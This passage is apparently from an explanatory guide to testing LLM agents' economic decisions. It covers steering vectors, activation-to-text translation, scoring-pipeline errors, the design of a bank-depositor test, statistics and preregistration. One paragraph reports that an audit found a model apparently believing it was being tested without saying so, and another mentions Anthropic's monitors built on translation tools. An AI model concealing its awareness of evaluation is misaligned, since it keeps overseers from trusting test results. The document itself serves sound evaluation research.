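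*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by testing an intervention in games that were not used to find it. The researchers used the Dictator Game to derive a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers to add to the model's activations. They then applied it in the trust game, where an investor decides how much of a sum to entrust to another player. The model invested 16.4% of its money without the vector, 43.2% when they added it and 2.8% when they subtracted it.

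The vector affects more than one game, but what it represents is less certain. An investor in the trust game may hope to get more money back, so a large investment could come from optimism instead of generosity. A vector that made the model write larger numbers would also raise investments. The researchers therefore applied the vector to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, in which generosity plays no role.

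Even if a vector represents only altruism, adding it just shows that altruism can raise the investment. The original 16.4% might have had some other cause, just as adding a rule to a simulated agent doesn't show how the agent was choosing before. To test whether the depositor's agent normally relies on its estimate of p, a tester could copy the relevant activations from a case with a 4% risk into one with a 14% risk. If those activations carry the estimate that the agent acts on, the agent should now stay. Both values occur in ordinary cases, so this is also less likely than adding a vector to push the model into a state it never normally enters.

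Probes and steering vectors require the tester to guess in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by translating activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model turns activations into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed the audit's findings with independent methods.

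The confirmation was necessary because the training does not directly reward a true description. A phrase could help the second copy with reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a related tool that picks out individual concepts at intermediate stages of the model's processing. In their preliminary tests, the new version identified the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Like a probe, the tool can show that a quantity is present, but showing that the choice depends on that quantity requires an intervention.

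According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translation into text is making good progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translation tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

A tester can check a translation of an agent's activations into words the same way as any other verbal explanation. Suppose the depositor's agent leaves the money in the bank, and the translation includes the thought that the bank is probably fictional. The tester can suppress that thought in the activations, run the case again, and see whether the agent still leaves the money there.

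## Building and scoring a complete test

Errors in the code that records and scores the answers can make even a well-designed test give wrong results. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked their own earlier study against its raw transcripts and withdrew several of its main findings. In that study, seven models played 1,855 games, some against each other and some against copies of themselves. Most of the problems came from a length limit, a wrong benchmark and a software error, any of which could easily affect a test of the depositor.

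### Empty answers recorded as choices

Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Models trained to reason at length often reached the limit before they answered, and the program then filled in a fixed action without reporting an error. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fixed action was to defect. These automatic defections made up 78% of the recorded moves of Kimi K2, one of these models, and the researchers had originally interpreted them as well-timed strategic defection. In an auction, the program bid half of the item's value to the bidder, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly.

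The filled-in moves also distorted the results of models that had answered properly, because those models had played against them. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted only real replies, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stayed between 89% and 95%. In the original records, it had fallen to 76%.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A cybersecurity benchmark limited each answer to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests returned an error message. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

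### The wrong benchmark

One of the games in the audited study was about bluffing. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least as high, and sets a level at which to challenge the other player's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. Challenging a bluff gains the challenger 4 points, and challenging an honest claim loses 2. If a share b of the claims at some level are bluffs, a challenge therefore gains on average

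4b − 2(1 − b) = 6b − 2

which is zero when b is 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, exactly a third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are bluffs. Players with a 1 claim 5 or 6, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest.

The researchers measured how often models bluffed when they held a 1, 2 or 3. In equilibrium, models would always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3, a rate of 2/3. In the last two rounds, the bluff rate was 0.515 among the 538 real replies. The recorded rate was 0.344 because the program had also entered 268 empty replies as honest claims. This happened to be close to 0.340, which the original study gave as the equilibrium rate, so the models seemed to have converged on the equilibrium. The 0.340 figure came from a set of payoffs that the program didn't use.

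### A zero that meant "no data"

The researchers had also described the bluffing game to two models in three ways: as a story about claims and challenges, in academic language, and as a bare list of payoffs. They originally reported that the models stopped bluffing altogether when the story was removed. In fact, the program had failed to log the choices in the place where the analysis looked for them. The analysis found nothing there and reported a bluff rate of zero. These are the corrected rates, from ten games per version:

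| | Story | Academic language | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |

Removing the story did not change Claude Haiku's bluff rate but raised GPT-4o mini's about eightfold, the opposite of the original finding. The cause is still unclear because the versions differed in more than style. Unlike the story, the other two versions showed in every round which claims the player could make and did not use the word "bluff".

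### One number against the theories

After correcting the data, Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested whether game theory could predict when the language models would bluff. For comparison, they calculated each language model's average bluff rate in 70% of the games and used that rate to predict its choices in the other 30%. For all five language models with usable data, the average rate predicted choices at least as well as every equilibrium model they tried.

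Average bluff rates ranged from 11% for GPT-4o mini to 73% for Claude Haiku. A constant prediction of 2/3, the overall equilibrium rate for players with a 1, 2 or 3, was about as accurate for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 as their own averages, but only because those averages happened to be close to 2/3. The equilibrium also predicts which numbers a player will bluff with, and this prediction failed for every model. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although a player with a 3 should never bluff.

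The researchers also tried a theory in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones. It did badly too, but its formula for the value of a bluff still used the payoffs from the original study, so this result is little evidence against the theory.

The audit suggests four checks for any test of this kind:

- Keep the raw transcripts, and recalculate the main results from them.
- Count invalid replies separately, for each model and each condition.
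- Work out the right answer from the payoffs in the program, which may differ from those in the write-up.
- Compare every theory with the agent's own average rate, on data that the tester did not use to calculate the average.

The third check is feasible even for fairly complex games. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, solved 27 of its 50 games and had ten models play against the solutions. One model almost always chose an equilibrium action, but no model randomised between actions as the equilibrium does. A tester who checked only whether each move was an equilibrium action would have missed the lack of randomisation.

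### Four cases for the depositor

The depositor test needs cases in which different ways of deciding lead to different choices. Changing two numbers in the prompt is enough. One version of the prompt could be:

> Of every 1,000 banks like yours, 40 fail. An inspector has issued a warning about your bank. Inspectors issue this warning for 80% of the banks that fail and 20% of the banks that do not. If you withdraw, you receive 100. If you stay, you receive 105 if the bank survives and 50 if it fails. Other depositors do not affect your bank. A computer drew the payments at random, so they give no information about the bank. Your goal is to maximise the expected amount of money you receive. You may reason first. End with a line that contains only WITHDRAW or STAY.

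By the calculation given earlier, the probability of failure is 1/7. In the placebo version, inspectors issue the warning for 80% of both kinds of bank, so the probability stays at 4%. The other number that changes is the payment after a failure, which is 50 or 80. If F is this payment and p is the probability of failure, staying pays on average

105(1 − p) + Fp = 105 − (105 − F)p

This is more than 100 when p is below 5/(105 − F). The threshold is 1/11 when F is 50, as before, and 1/5 when F is 80.

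| Report | Payment after failure | Probability of failure | Threshold | Average from staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 50 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 97.1 | Withdraw |
| Warning | 80 | 14.3% | 20% | 101.4 | Stay |
| Placebo | 50 | 4% | 9.1% | 102.8 | Stay |
| Placebo | 80 | 4% | 20% | 104.0 | Stay |

A risk-neutral agent should withdraw only when it has both a real warning and the low payment. The share of correct answers would be a poor score for this test, because an agent that always stays gets three of the four cases right. The pattern across the cases is more useful:

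| How the agent decides | Warning, 50 | Warning, 80 | Placebo, 50 | Placebo, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares expected values | Withdraw | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Withdraws from a troubled bank, whatever the payments | Withdraw | Withdraw | Stay | Stay |
| Withdraws whenever it sees the word "warning" | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Ignores the report and assumes a 4% risk | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
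| Ignores the report and avoids low payments | Withdraw | Stay | Withdraw | Stay |
| Chooses at random | 50% each | 50% each | 50% each | 50% each |

No two rows are the same, so the test has identifiability for these six processes. A single number captures the most important difference. Write W50 for the percentage of withdrawals with a warning and a payment of 50, P80 for the percentage with the placebo and a payment of 80, and so on. The *contrast* is

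(W50 − W80) − (P50 − P80)

The contrast measures how much more the payment matters when the risk is real. It is 100 points for an agent that compares expected values and zero for every other row. If an agent compares expected values in 60% of its replies and follows a mixture of the other rows in the rest, the contrast is 60 points.

The four cases can't rule out every shortcut. An agent that withdraws whenever it sees two bad signs, such as a worrying report and a large possible loss, also gets a contrast of 100. A fifth case tests for this shortcut by keeping the warning and the payment of 50 but lowering the payment for withdrawing from 100 to 95. Both bad signs remain, but staying is now the better choice because it still pays 97.1 on average.

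### Allowing for mistakes

Real agents make some mistakes even when they mostly follow expected values. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, using the softmax formula. For the depositor, it becomes

probability of withdrawing = 1 / (1 + exp(α × (average from staying − 100)))

When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it picks the better option more reliably. With α at 1, the predicted withdrawal rates in the four cases are 95%, 19%, 6% and 2%, and the contrast is 71. Mistakes should be most common when the agent gets the warning and the payment is 80, because a wrong choice there lowers the average payoff by only 1.4.

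Helzner presents α as a measure of an agent's choices, not the process behind them. He also found that, with realistic amounts of data, little could be learned about an agent's beliefs and utilities from its choices alone, even when they gave a good estimate of α. This is a good reason to state the probabilities and the goal in the prompt.

### What doesn't depend on attitude to risk

Some predictions hold even for an agent with a different goal. Suppose the agent values an amount of money x at u(x), where more money is always better. The expected utility of staying is

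(1 − p)u(105) + p·u(F)

Raising F from 50 to 80 increases the expected utility of staying by p(u(80) − u(50)), which is positive for any increasing u. Withdrawing is still worth u(100). A higher payment after a failure therefore can't make staying less attractive, however cautious the agent is. By the same reasoning, a higher probability of failure can't make staying more attractive.

The exact point at which the agent should switch does depend on its attitude to risk. It is

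(u(105) − u(100)) / (u(105) − u(F))

If utility is the square root of the payment, the thresholds are about 7.8% and 19%, so this mildly cautious agent should make the same four choices as a risk-neutral one. A more cautious agent might choose differently. For example, if payments of 50, 80, 100 and 105 have utilities of 0, 12, 19 and 20, then with the warning and the payment of 80, staying has an expected utility of 20 × 6/7 + 12 × 1/7, or about 18.9, just below the 19 from withdrawing. This agent should withdraw in both warning cases and stay in both placebo cases, which are the same choices an agent would make if it withdrew from any troubled bank.

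*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) points out that a choice between gambles can also reflect how much extra money is worth to the agent. The tester can't separate this from caution with only four cases, so the main test should tell the agent to maximise expected money. To see how the agent behaves without that instruction, the tester can delete it and run the cases again. The tester should then score only the two comparative predictions, that withdrawals don't rise with the payment after a failure and don't fall when the risk rises.

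### Wordings and runs

The tester writes 30 wordings of the prompt, and a second person checks them. Every wording appears in all five cases. Within each case, the tester varies which action comes first and whether it is labeled A or B, which makes four layouts. The agent replies twice to each layout, so the whole test takes 30 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 1,200 replies.

The test uses thirty wordings because the earlier example, with five, left a very wide margin of error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a similar effect on school mathematics questions that a program generated from templates. Scores on 100 questions from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 questions came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

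To choose the number of wordings for the depositor, the tester calculates the contrast separately for each one. Suppose a pilot suggests that the true contrast varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 25 points. Chance variation between runs adds to this. If the withdrawal rates are close to those predicted with α at 1, R runs of each case add 0.28/R to the variance, where 0.28 is the sum of rate × (1 − rate) over the four main cases. With eight runs, the variance of the measured contrast is

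0.25² + 0.28/8 = 0.0975

which is a standard deviation of about 31 points.

The tester now has to decide what result would count as support. A reasonable requirement is that the whole 95% interval for the contrast lies above 50 points, so that comparing expected values would have to account for more than half of the replies in a mixture of the six processes. If the true contrast is 71, the tester has a margin of 21 points. The number of wordings that gives a 90% chance of meeting the requirement is about

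(1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.0975 / 0.21² ≈ 23.2

where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 1.28 from the 90% chance. This rounds up to 24, and 30 wordings leave some room for error in the pilot's estimate. With the same number of replies, other designs would give these results:

| Wordings | Runs per wording and case | Standard error of the contrast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 11.7 points | ±32 points |
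| 10 | 24 | 8.6 points | ±19 points |
| 30 | 8 | 5.7 points | ±12 points |
| 60 | 4 | 4.7 points | ±9 points |

Going from 30 wordings to 60 narrows the interval only a little, and somebody has to write and check the extra ones. Running each wording several times also helps. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single reply per prompt makes it impossible to distinguish the prompt's effect from random variation.

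Wording doesn't always matter this much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in one safety benchmark's average score, while the choice of models to judge the answers contributed 44%. He recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before spending the rest of the budget. The depositor test needs no judge, so its pilot should mainly compare wordings, layouts and repeated runs. In Qiu's experiments, pilots with fewer than 15 sources were much less reliable. The main test should not reuse the pilot's wordings or close paraphrases of them.

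### Invalid replies

A reply is valid if the model finished it and its last line contains exactly one of the two words. The tester should record why each reply ended, because a program can often extract an answer from a reply that was cut off. In one condition of the experiments in *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), 63% of the replies reached the length limit, but the program still read an answer from them.

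If a request returns an error message, the model hasn't answered, and the tester can send the same request again. But refusals, unfinished answers and answers in the wrong format are part of how the agent behaves. The tester should keep them as a third category rather than retry, which could bias the results towards cases that are easy to answer.

The pilot should also determine the length limit. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, counts a rerun as adequate if the limit cuts off at most 1% of the answers, and the depositor test can apply the same 1% threshold to all invalid replies in each case. Raising the limit may not be enough. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, successive increases lowered the share of unfinished answers from 80% to 50% and then 31%, but many remained unfinished, apparently because harder problems led to longer answers.

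A tester can ask the agent for probabilities instead of extracting an action from its text. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), each depositor in a simulated bank run reports how likely it is to withdraw, and the program draws the action at random with that probability. The reported probability also shows how close the agent is to switching actions. But it may not match how often the model would actually withdraw, so the tester should compare reported probabilities with actual choices in some of the cases. An agent that maximises expected money should report 0% or 100% in all five cases, since it is never indifferent.

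### Registering the plan

*Preregistering* a test means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why this matters with a test of anchoring on arbitrary numbers. She combined nine models with different system prompts, questions, anchors and rules for excluding outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed a stronger effect than in people, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved away from the anchor. Each version was defensible, so a researcher who chose one after seeing the results could have reached almost any conclusion.

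For the depositor, the registered plan should contain:

- the exact version of the model, the temperature, the length limit and the rule for repeating failed requests
- the full text of all 30 wordings, and the program that reads the replies
- the table of predictions, and the definition of a valid reply
- the requirements for support: a contrast whose 95% interval lies above 50 points, withdrawals in less than half of the valid replies in the fifth case, and at most 1% invalid replies in every case
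- the results of the pilot, and every prompt and model that the tester tried before settling on the plan

The last item addresses one objection to preregistration, that a researcher can search for a prompt that works and then register only that one. Dishonest researchers can still hide their search, but they have to lie to do so. The economist John Horton and colleagues also object that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse because it makes searching so easy, which seems right. Releasing the code doesn't solve the problem, because others can then repeat the final experiment but can't see how many versions came before it.

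In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter method. The researcher registers the plan and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so the researcher cannot tune the prompt to that model. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on two tasks where the true effect was zero. About 73% of the time, a configuration that had produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. In a registered follow-up with a new model, six of seven false effects disappeared. This method suits general claims about language models, but an owner who wants to know how a particular agent behaves still has to test that agent.

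### A result that supports expected-value reasoning

Suppose the test produces these invented results, with 240 replies per case:

| Case | Withdraw | Stay | Invalid | Withdrawals among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, 50 | 218 | 21 | 1 | 91% |
| Warning, 80 | 45 | 194 | 1 | 19% |
| Placebo, 50 | 17 | 223 | 0 | 7% |
| Placebo, 80 | 5 | 234 | 1 | 2% |
| Warning, 50, withdrawing pays 95 | 29 | 210 | 1 | 12% |

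The contrast is 67 points. If its standard deviation across the 30 wordings is 31 points, the 95% interval runs from about 56 to 79, which meets the requirement. The fifth case rules out the rule about two bad signs, since the agent mostly stayed with both signs present. Mistakes were also most common with the warning and the payment of 80, where they cost the least.

The agent withdrew in 30% of the valid replies in the four main cases. Given only this average, the best prediction is STAY every time, which would be right 70% of the time. Predictions from the rule about troubled banks would be right 75% of the time, and predictions from expected values 91% of the time. The expected-value predictions used none of these data, so the comparison is fair. If the tester had estimated α from the data first, they should have used half of the wordings for the estimate and made the predictions for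 the other half.

### A result that only appears to

Now suppose another agent takes the same test, and the program records every invalid reply as STAY:

| Case | Withdraw | Stay | Invalid | Withdrawals as recorded | Withdrawals among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, 50 | 208 | 20 | 12 | 87% | 91% |
| Warning, 80 | 47 | 11 | 182 | 20% | 81% |
| Placebo, 50 | 12 | 219 | 9 | 5% | 5% |
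| Placebo, 80 | 6 | 226 | 8 | 3% | 3% |
| Warning, 50, withdrawing pays 95 | 51 | 16 | 173 | 21% | 76% |

The recorded rates look almost as good as the first agent's, with a contrast of 65 points. Among the valid replies, the contrast is only about 8 points, and the agent seems to withdraw from any troubled bank, whatever the payments. Nearly all the apparent sensitivity to the payments came from replies that the length limit cut off.

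The finished replies don't establish that this agent follows the rule about troubled banks, because the unfinished ones are concentrated in the two cases where the warning suggests withdrawing and the payments favour staying. Perhaps the agent answered quickly when it followed the rule and ran out of space when it did the calculation. With the payment of 80, the true withdrawal rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all 182 unfinished replies would have ended in STAY, to 95%, if all of them would have ended in WITHDRAW.

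The agent fails the registered requirement on invalid replies, so this run supports neither explanation. The tester should raise the length limit and run all five cases again, because changing the limit in only two of them would add another difference between the cases. *CleanScore* faced a similar problem when its registered limit turned out to be too short. It logged the change before the rerun and reported the new result beside the original.
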